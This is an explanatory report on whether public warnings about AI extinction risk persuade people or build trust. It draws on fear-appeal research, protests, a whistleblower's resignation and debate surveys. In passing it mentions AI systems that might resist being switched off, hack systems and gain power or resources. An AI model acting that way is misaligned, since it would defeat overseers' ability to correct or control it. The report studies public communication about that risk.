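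Still, people seem to want remedies more than further warnings, even for dangers they cannot control alone. Witte cites a poll, taken after the Chernobyl accident, of people living near two French nuclear power stations. Only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. Another 43% asked about preventing accidents and the effects of radioactivity.

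### Frightening messages usually persuade people a little

If Witte is right, a frightening message without a credible remedy should achieve nothing, or even make people less willing to act. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested this idea and many others in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. It covered 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared the attitudes, intentions or behavior of people who received a frightening message with those of people who received a milder message or none.

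On average, the frightening messages moved people 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, so a typical person who received one ended up closer to the recommended view than about 61% of the comparison group. Some messages included an efficacy statement, which assured people that the remedy worked or that they could carry it out. The effect was 0.43 for those messages and 0.21 for the rest.

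Messages with an efficacy statement therefore had about twice the effect of those without one, as Witte's theory would suggest. But even the messages without one had a positive effect on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no kind of message, recommended behavior or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired. Fear appeals do sometimes backfire in small experiments. In one by Smalec and Klingle, a frightening message about bulimia had an effect of −0.60 when it described getting help as difficult and +1.40 when it described it as easy. However, each figure comes from only 22 people, and the pattern does not appear in the larger body of evidence.

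Tannenbaum and colleagues also found no sign of the critical point. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones. This suggests that making a warning about AI more than moderately frightening is probably wasted effort, though it may do no harm.

A frightening message can reassure people that a remedy works or that they are capable of carrying it out. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, analyzed the two reassurances separately across 158 comparisons, counting only effects on intentions and behavior. Messages that said the remedy works had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that did not. Telling people that they could carry out the remedy made no measurable difference. Only one experiment had varied the two independently, so it is too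 early to dismiss the second kind of reassurance as useless. But a speaker with five minutes would do better to present evidence that independent testing catches dangerous models than to explain how easy it is to write to a legislator.

Some health psychologists think results like these make fear appeals look more effective than they are. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behavior. In the six that qualified, threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high. Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, concluded that the evidence does not support positive effects of fear appeals. White and Albarracín (2018), in *Investigating Belief Falsehood*, replied that fear appeals do change behavior in laboratory experiments.

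The two sides disagree mainly about whether a threat without a credible remedy does a little good or none. The stricter standard, which counts only changes in behavior, makes sense for smoking, since a smoker who merely intends to quit is no healthier. A campaign for an AI law also needs some people to act, but it can gain from changed attitudes alone because politicians read polls.

There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these findings to AI. First, even the messages without an efficacy statement recommended something, such as a vaccination or a medical test. A scientist who says only "I am terrified of what we are building" recommends nothing, and the meta-analyses do not cover that case. Second, about four fifths of the samples concerned health. Messages about the environment or society are a better comparison because there, as with AI, one person's conduct barely changes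 the danger. For these messages, Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06, and Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, found 0.24. Both estimates come from few experiments, but they suggest that a warning about a shared danger may change what people think more easily than what they do.

### Headlines about extinction did not distract people from present harms

Many critics of extinction warnings say that they draw attention and money to imagined catastrophes when AI is already hurting people. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the distraction argument. The editors of the journal *Nature* made a version of it in 2023, when they called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks instead (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*).

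Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such warnings have this effect on individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about either AI as a threat to humanity, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times.

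Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. People who had read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms than the control group did.

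One result suggested that existential headlines distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many tests, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment repeated the question with more people and found no such drop, so the earlier result was probably due to chance.

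These participants also did not deny the danger after an extinction warning, although Witte's theory would lead us to expect denial from frightened people who see no way out. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that newcomers to the subject likewise tended to raise their estimates of the risk at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. But five headlines are only mildly frightening, and they may never have brought anyone near the critical point.

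In every group, participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of both about the same. We might expect people who were really imagining the end of humanity to rate its impact far above that of biased software. Perhaps the scale didn't go high enough to show the difference, or perhaps people find extinction hard to picture.

The experiments settle only part of the distraction argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, points out that warnings about the far future could still affect funding and regulators' attention. Ministers have limited time, even if voters can worry about two things at once. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to support a petition for responsible AI development and asked others about AI policy, but their article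 focuses on how people saw the risks.

### Extinction messages ranked last in a test for campaigners

A warning can raise people's estimate of a danger without making them do anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have had this effect. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. The other two work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four take the danger of extinction seriously and ask how to recruit other people.

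They blame three psychological barriers. The best known is people's reluctance to think about their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, and people defend themselves by dismissing the reminder and holding more tightly to what they already believe. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage more easily with information they can connect to their own lives, and few can connect an AI takeover to theirs.

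The evidence for the barrier about death is weaker than Trippenbach and colleagues imply. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from terror management theory, using the 89 samples in which a message mentioned death, and judged that the data supported none of them. However, when researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for those that did not. After more than two weeks, the death messages averaged 0.35. This hints at an early defensive reaction that wears off, but the experiments differed in many other ways. Even on the first day, the messages that mentioned death moved people slightly in the intended direction.

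Lack of personal experience is a more plausible barrier, and it can change. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did influence public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that it succeeded because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. By the same reasoning, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 may have made loss of control easier to imagine than it was when they wrote, although nobody died in it.

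They acknowledge that they had no direct experimental evidence that any of these barriers affects warnings about AI. They did test campaign messages to find out which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they had 1,063 Americans compare 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

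Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about existential risk came last overall. According to the abstract, they came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results they were last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method only ranks the messages, so it cannot show that the lowest one fails. A person who finds all 18 persuasive still has to choose a least compelling one every time. The study had no comparison group that saw no messages, and nobody followed up to see whether participants signed anything. The focus groups give a reason to doubt that the winning theme, jobs, would move people to political action. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

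Three messages are also a small sample of what people could say about extinction. The average for mental health fell sharply because of a single message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. An awkward sentence could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way. Seismic had also identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in its own survey that June, so it was testing a strategy it was inclined to favor.

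Trippenbach and colleagues also wrote that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risk. The level of concern in the autumn 2026 polls casts doubt on that claim, though it does not show how much concern had grown. The ABC poll supports their ranking, since extinction came below job losses there too.

They advise campaigning on jobs and children and steering the resulting anger toward testing, audits and liability rules, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. This could work, since one testing law can serve several purposes. But a parent who joins a campaign about chatbots and children, and later discovers that its organizers were mainly worried about extinction, could feel used and lose trust in them. The campaigners could avoid this by stating both concerns from the start, and Hoes and Gilardi's results give them little reason to fear that mentioning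 extinction would weaken concern about children.

### What fear does to trust in the speaker

None of these studies tested whether a frightening message without an explanation makes people trust the speaker or the proposal less. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, but not trust in the source of a warning. Trippenbach and colleagues measured how compelling a message was, and someone can find a message compelling without trusting the organization behind it.

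Tannenbaum and colleagues expected a frightening message to work better when it came from a respected public body or a friend than from a company with something to sell, but they could not test this because too few experiments had described the source. This gap matters for AI because many of the warnings come from people who sell it.

A few of the experiments in their collection varied the source. In Fukada's 1975 experiment, women read messages about syphilis testing that had high or low efficacy and came from a more or less credible source. The effect was −0.19 when both efficacy and credibility were low, 0.31 when only efficacy was high, 0.58 when only credibility was high, and 0.89 when both were high. Two other experiments that varied credibility found much smaller differences, and in one of them the less credible source did slightly better. These experiments show that trust in the speaker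 can change the effect of a frightening message, but not whether such a message changes trust in the speaker.

Research on fear appeals also varies the remedy far more often than the explanation of the danger, and the two are easy to confuse. One scientist can explain in detail why an AI system might resist being switched off but offer no remedy, while another can demand a ban without giving reasons. Witte's theory is mostly about listeners who lack a remedy. Those who lack an explanation may have a different problem, because they cannot tell whether the fear is reasonable and must decide whether to take the speaker's word.

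Listeners may see a speaker's visible fear as honest, or they may see it as pressure and reject the warning as manipulation, as Witte describes. Researchers could test this by filming one scientist giving the same warning in four versions: by itself, with an explanation of the danger, with a remedy, and with both. They would then ask viewers how much they trusted the scientist and, separately, how far they would rely on the remedy. They should repeat the experiment with a company executive, whose fear viewers may interpret differently.

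## Is it unfair to display fear of AI in public without offering an explanation?

Hunger strikes, blockades and resignation posts show strangers that somebody is afraid of AI, often without explaining why. This could be unfair even if researchers found that audiences trust a visibly frightened scientist. Whether it is unfair depends partly on what the protesters asked for and how much they explained, and both varied a good deal.

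### What protesters demanded and how much they explained

On September 1, 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and stopped eating. The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reports that he took vitamins and electrolytes but no calories. RealClearBooks' *Inside the AI Resistance* (2026) describes the chalkboard that passers-by saw, with the words "Hunger Strike Day 1, Anthropic: Stop the Race to General Intelligence!" The chalkboard did not explain general intelligence, which here means AI that can match people at most mental work, or why anyone should fear it.

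Reichstadter wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the existential risk and call for an end to AI development. Amodei had already granted much of the second demand by signing the 2023 statement on extinction. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* recounts that Amodei did not respond, and that Reichstadter ended his hunger strike after 30 days because his body was beginning to shut down. Wilkins, in *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters*, reports that Reichstadter had posted a longer statement on LessWrong, a forum where people have debated AI risk for years. A passer-by would have had to ask about the statement or search for it.

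Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London the same month. Trazzi had one demand, which Dazed quotes from an open letter to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Trazzi wanted Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing its most advanced models if every other major AI company in the West and China did the same. The condition made this far more modest than Reichstadter's demands.

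Both men published statements. Trazzi wrote that experts were warning of a danger to people's lives, and Sheremet pointed out that Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement. Knowing who else is worried is useful, but it does not explain how AI could kill anyone.

The two best-known protest groups, PauseAI and Stop AI, disagree about tactics. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants to halt the most advanced AI development and keeps to lawful protest. In April 2026 its separate American organization held a demonstration on Capitol Hill and met with members of Congress, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). The head of that organization, Holly Elmore, had earlier expelled Reichstadter and another activist, Sam Kirchner, because they wanted to break the law. The two men founded Stop AI in 2024. It demands a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence,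 meaning AI far more capable than people, its interim leader told KALW radio (*Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, 2025).

On February 22, 2025, Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, and other members of Stop AI chained the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. According to the trial evidence in CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*, police told them they could continue on a public sidewalk a few feet away, but they refused to move. In 2026 a jury convicted Kaufmyn, and a judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, seven of which she had to serve.

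The trial produced a fuller explanation than the blockade had. Kaufmyn hoped to plead necessity, a defense that excuses breaking the law to prevent a greater harm, so her side had a reason to present evidence that AI was dangerous. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her. The jury still convicted her. Russell testified more than a year after the protest, so probably few of the people who had walked past the chained door heard him.

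Billboards leave little room for reasons. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would fit on one. A driver who saw only the title would learn that somebody expected human extinction, but would have to read the book to learn why.

### Coxon explained more than his first post suggested

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 reached a far larger audience than these protests. His announcement on X drew more than 115 million views, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. In the opening post, he wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, that neither was behaving responsibly, and that they were gambling with people's lives.

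Coxon gave his reasons further down the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish. He wrote that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and gain real power and resources, and that the people building them sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic's staff, he said, understood the risk but carried on because they expected nobody else to act responsibly. He thought American companies could agree to control their pace, and that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

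RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports that he gave an interview to The Wall Street Journal at the same time. In the interview, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he argued that companies racing each other and their Chinese rivals cannot avoid compromising on safety. So only people who stopped reading after the first post saw the alarm without the explanation. There may have been many of them, because a single post is much easier to share than a thread or a newspaper interview.

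The next day he told Axios, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", a remark that Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, placed at the start of the interview. He also said that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. Someone who had read only his accusation that the company was not behaving responsibly might well have assumed that he had. This qualification probably reached a small fraction of the people who had seen the accusation, which is a drawback of raising the alarm before explaining it, even when the speaker is honest and answers questions within a day.

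### The case that such displays are unfair

The charge of unfairness has four premises:

1. The people who see the display did not choose to be frightened.
2. They cannot check whether the danger is real.
3. The protester gives them nothing to do about it.
4. The display works on their feelings and does not give them reasons.

If all four are true, the protester has made strangers anxious and given them nothing they can use.

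Health campaigners have faced similar complaints. In 2010 New York City's health department ran a television advertisement called *It's Never Just HIV*, which showed the bone loss, dementia and cancer that can come with the infection. Some gay organizations protested that it stigmatized people with HIV. Ronald Bayer and Amy Fairchild, who study the ethics and history of public health, argued in 2016 that this and other frightening campaigns can be justified when they protect enough people. But in 2004 Gerard Hastings, Martine Stead and John Webb worried that people cannot easily avoid a message in the mass media, and that it may leave those least able to change their behavior anxious or guilty.

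People rarely choose to see a protest, a war photograph or a newspaper headline, so lack of choice alone does not make a display unfair. It matters more when the audience cannot easily avoid the message or includes children, who may be unable to put it in perspective. This is a much stronger objection to a billboard beside a school than to the London hunger strikers, who addressed the managers and staff of a company that builds AI.

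Most people cannot check a claim about superintelligence themselves, and an explanation often would not change that. Even most of the AI researchers Field surveyed were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. Listeners can still judge a speaker indirectly. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested in 2001 that a layperson choosing between experts can look at how they argue, whether other experts agree, what their credentials are, whether they have something to gain and how often they have been right.

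Coxon's audience could do some of this. They knew where he had worked and that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He still held shares in OpenAI, so an industry-wide slowdown might cost him money. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. An anonymous billboard provides almost none of this information.

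An explanation also helps people who cannot follow it, because other experts can respond to it. When Coxon argues that competition forces companies to cut corners, a critic can look for companies that slowed down under pressure, but a chalkboard with only a call to stop a race contains no argument to rebut.

The complaint that protesters give people nothing to do applies to the hunger strikes, whose demands only Amodei or Hassabis could have met, but not to PauseAI, which invites people to sign petitions, join protests and campaign for new laws. Coxon asked researchers at AI companies to demand different working conditions, but asked little of anyone else. Experiments on fear appeals suggest that a frightening message usually persuades people more when it includes a remedy that works.

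A warning without a remedy can still be fair. A doctor who finds an incurable disease normally tells the patient, who may want to make plans or spend time with family. But the doctor can answer questions and find out how much the patient wants to know, which a billboard cannot do. The comparison is therefore a stronger defense of protesters who will stop and talk than of slogans.

### When does frightening people become manipulation?

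Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, which matters for the claim that these displays replace reasons with feelings. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulators try to give others beliefs, desires or emotions that fall short of the manipulators' own standards. On this view, a protester who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and wants others to be as frightened as that belief warrants, is not manipulating anyone. The protester may be wrong about AI, but is trying to make others see the world as the protester does.

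Exaggeration does count as manipulation on Noggle's account. Suppose a campaigner puts the chance of extinction at 10% but, to get more attention, puts up a billboard saying that everyone will die. The campaigner is trying to produce more fear than their own beliefs support. Yudkowsky could put up the same billboard honestly, because he thinks extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods.

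The legal scholar Cass Sunstein set a stricter test in 2015, calling an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. By this test, even a sincere slogan could be manipulative if it produced panic and little thought. But a striking display can also make people start thinking about something they had ignored. Much depends on whether the display raises a question people can investigate or presses them to act before they have time to do so.

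Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence. A hunger striker with a chalkboard hides very little, so on their account the strikes were probably not manipulative. A company that used talk of extinction to make its product seem powerful, while pretending only to warn people, would be a much clearer case of manipulation.

A hunger strike gives onlookers good evidence that the striker is sincere, because people seldom starve themselves for a belief they do not hold. Onlookers who are moved by the suffering may also take it as evidence that the striker is right, though it is poor evidence of that. The strike also pressures its target, who may feel responsible if the striker dies. That pressure can be unfair to Amodei or Hassabis even if nobody has misled the public.

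### Defenses of protesting first and explaining later

Defenders of such displays can answer that a sincere warning respects people more than silence does. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press but admit their fears in private. If he is right, they have withheld fears that the public might want to know about. But people who want to warn others can usually explain their fear too, so the defense is strongest for someone who must warn quickly or can say only a few words.

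Ordinary protesters also find it hard to get attention by explaining their views. On the morning Kaufmyn was due in court, Stop AI held a press conference at San Francisco's City Hall, with speakers and about 20 members. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came after receiving the group's press release. Kaufmyn's jailing attracted far more attention. Democracy Now! opened a broadcast with her case and then interviewed Connor Leahy, an AI researcher and campaigner, about superintelligence. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* presented her reasons to readers in India.

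Martin Luther King Jr. defended direct action in similar terms in 1963, writing from jail in Birmingham, Alabama, that it creates enough tension to make a community confront an issue it has refused to negotiate. He also wrote at length about the injustice he was protesting, and could point to laws and beatings that anyone in Birmingham could see. AI protesters arguably need to explain more, because the danger they warn about is mostly still to come, and they lose their best excuse for not explaining it once news cameras arrive.

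Kaufmyn described going to jail as "sounding the alarm", according to International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026). People don't expect a fire alarm to come with an explanation, and psychology research gives the comparison some support. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that fire alarms work mainly by making it socially acceptable to react, since everyone knows that everyone else has heard them. A visibly frightened protester might do the same for people who are privately worried about AI but do not want to look foolish.

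People trust a fire alarm because somebody has tested it. They also know to leave the building when it sounds, and the fire brigade will soon find out whether there was a fire. None of this is true when protesters chain a door at OpenAI. Their protest is more like a stranger shouting "Fire!" in a theater, and if someone asked that stranger where the fire was, we would expect an answer.

Adults can look for an explanation themselves, and the hunger strikers' statements were online. But this takes time, and a person who searches for AI and extinction will find experts who contradict each other. It is reasonable to expect an audience to follow a link on a placard, but much less so to expect them to work out the protester's case from a slogan.

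Companies and governments owe the public more explanation than protesters do. AI companies create the risk, know most about their own models and can pay people to explain them. Governments have schools, public broadcasters and scientific advisers. At the City Hall press conference, Kaufmyn said she had blocked OpenAI partly because Altman had described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Altman is a chief executive and can get public attention whenever he likes, so it would be odd to expect a fuller explanation from Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, than from him.

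The charge of unfairness therefore applies most strongly to executives who frighten people without explaining themselves, and to anonymous billboards. It applies only partly to Reichstadter's chalkboard and Coxon's first post, because both men had given their reasons elsewhere. It mostly doesn't apply to PauseAI's meetings with legislators or to Trazzi's strike, which had a published demand and a named target. The blockade of OpenAI also raises the question of whether it was fair to the people who wanted to use the door, which better leaflets would not have settled.

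### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Critics make the more serious accusation that frightening rhetoric leads to violence. On April 10, 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where prosecutors say he threatened to burn down the building. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026) and also faces federal charges. Gunfire followed at the home within three days, but authorities attributed only the first attack to hatred of AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, 2026).

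Court filings describe writings in which Moreno-Gama called AI a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction". ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), which covered a pretrial hearing in July, reports that his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. Both accounts could be true. In June, SFist's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported that police had been looking for a woman who may have helped him, so it was not settled that the attacker had acted alone. The writings are evidence that Moreno-Gama feared extinction, but they do not show that other people's warnings caused the attack, or what he would have done if he had been well.

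Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, blamed apocalyptic rhetoric. She told Goldman that prominent people who keep insisting extinction is imminent can radicalize young, anxious followers without calling for violence. She also pointed to November 2025, when OpenAI told headquarters staff to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner, the co-founder of Stop AI, had threatened to murder people at its offices. During a dispute within the group, Kirchner had reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence, and then disappeared.

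Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies violent opposition to technology, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. Lubrano thought that ignoring people's concerns could make them resentful and lead a few to violence. Sam Altman called the fear of AI justified, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*.

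Safety groups condemned the attack at once. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit and PauseAI's largest single funder, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, according to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), although moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI added that he had no role in the group and had attended none of its events. It argued that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to restrain them.

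Stop AI said that Moreno-Gama had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. The group told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. Valerie Sizemore, one of its leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organizing mattered even more because it gave people "something other than violence to do".

One attack, allegedly by a man in a mental health crisis, cannot show whether warnings about extinction make violence more common. PauseAI's claim that peaceful movements prevent violence is just as hard to test, because nobody can count attacks that did not happen. Moreno-Gama had found two such groups, and if the charges are true, neither stopped him. Still, Weiss-Blatt describes a foreseeable danger. A desperate listener who is told that everyone will certainly die soon and that executives are to blame may conclude that almost anything is justified. Speakers who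 believe these claims have a particular duty to explain why violence would be wrong and would not make anyone safer, and to suggest lawful ways to act.

### What a fair display would include

Critics and defenders can agree that a display of fear should match what the speaker believes. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but possible should not announce it as certain. Speakers should also say how uncertain they are and what they have seen for themselves. Coxon could have added to his first post that he was worried about the race and had not seen Anthropic cutting corners.

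Critics and defenders of these displays are likely to disagree about when the reasons must be given. A critic would want them presented with the display, perhaps on a leaflet or a page linked from the placard, along with a bill to support or a meeting to attend. A defender might let a frightened person protest first and explain when asked, as long as the reasons exist and the person is willing to give them or can point to someone who will.

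Kaufmyn could meet the defender's standard by directing people to Russell, even if she could not explain the technical arguments herself. She would have to bring copies of Russell's argument to the blockade to satisfy the critic.

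## Do talks and debates about AI risk change minds, and do they build trust?

Speakers at talks and debates can give longer arguments than fit on a placard, and the audience can question them. Organizers of a few events have surveyed people's views before and after. These surveys measured how far opinions moved during the event, but they did not measure trust in the speakers.

### Newcomers at a Harvard talk became more worried

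On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions for about 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and for another 13 from the audience. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that large language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have.

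In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares compare the anonymous survey answers that 89 of the event's roughly 180 attendees gave before and after it. The main question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%.

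The median estimate rose from 50% to 70% and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median exaggerates the change because Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range, so it jumped 20 points once slightly more than half of the answers were at 60% or above. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

The less people had heard about the subject before, the more their views shifted. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

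| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

None of the ten self-described experts became more worried, and two became less worried. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts got more out of the objections Kestin raised. But two people are too few to show a trend (p = 0.25), and most experts had probably heard Soares's arguments already. The experts started out no more worried than everyone else, so they had as much room to become more worried.

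Respondents reported their prior familiarity only at the end of the survey. Those who found the talk surprising may have concluded that they had known little beforehand, which would produce some of this pattern.

People's confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most (by 0.80) among those who had heard only a little. Kestin and Soares think this shows that people had really updated their beliefs. The increase is also a little worrying, because an hour with one advocate is not much reason to feel sure about the future of humanity.

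There was no control group, so some people might have changed their answers because they were answering twice, or because they wanted to agree with a speaker who was still in the room. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early, the average change would look too large.

The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 YouGov poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems, but as the moderator and the speaker, they were measuring the success of their own event.

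None of the questions was about trust. The share who strongly agreed that AI risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, but a person can want governments to act without wanting them to take Soares's advice. For the main question, people also had to assume that almost nothing would restrain AI companies, so someone could put the risk at 90% and still expect laws to prevent the disaster. We therefore don't know whether the audience would have relied on the remedy Soares favors, an international halt to work on superintelligence.

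### The Munk Debate left its audience roughly where it started

Speakers at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, face opponents who are trying to win, whereas Soares faced a moderator with prepared objections. On June 22, 2023, the motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argued for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

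Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 92% said they might change their minds, according to the LessWrong post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* ("x-risk" means existential risk). The voting system apparently failed at the end of the evening, so the organizers asked for the second vote by email. An early count put support at 61%. The official result in Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) is a three-point swing against the motion, which implies about 64% support. LeCun and Mitchell won, even though most voters still disagreed with them, because the winner is the side that gains votes.

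The published totals show only the net change in support, not how many people changed their minds. In an audience of 100, support would fall from 67 to 64 if three people changed sides, but also if 20 people abandoned the motion and 17 others came round to it. The totals therefore don't support the statement, posted by Munk Debates (2023) six days after the debate, that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions.

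Opinion may not have fallen at all. If 300 randomly chosen people had replied to the email, chance alone could have shifted the result by about five points either way, and people who answer such emails may differ from those who don't. The safest conclusion is that the debate between four prominent researchers left the audience about as divided as before.

One commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that people without strong opinions drift toward fifty-fifty when they hear two equally clever sides. That drift would lower the figure for an audience that began at 67%. It could also help explain why the Harvard audience, which heard no opposing speaker, became more worried. But the events took place almost three years apart, and different audiences answered different questions, so the format may explain little of the difference in results.

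A single vote also doesn't show which argument persuaded people. LeCun thought machines smarter than people were possible but that engineers would keep them docile. Mitchell thought such machines were a long way off and that talk of extinction distracted from present harms. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts disagreements by whether they concern definitions, facts, causes or morals. By that scheme, LeCun and Bengio disagreed mainly about causes (whether a very capable machine would seek power), and Mitchell and Bengio more about facts (how close such machines are). Someone who voted against the motion because of Mitchell might change their mind as AI improved, while someone persuaded by LeCun might not.

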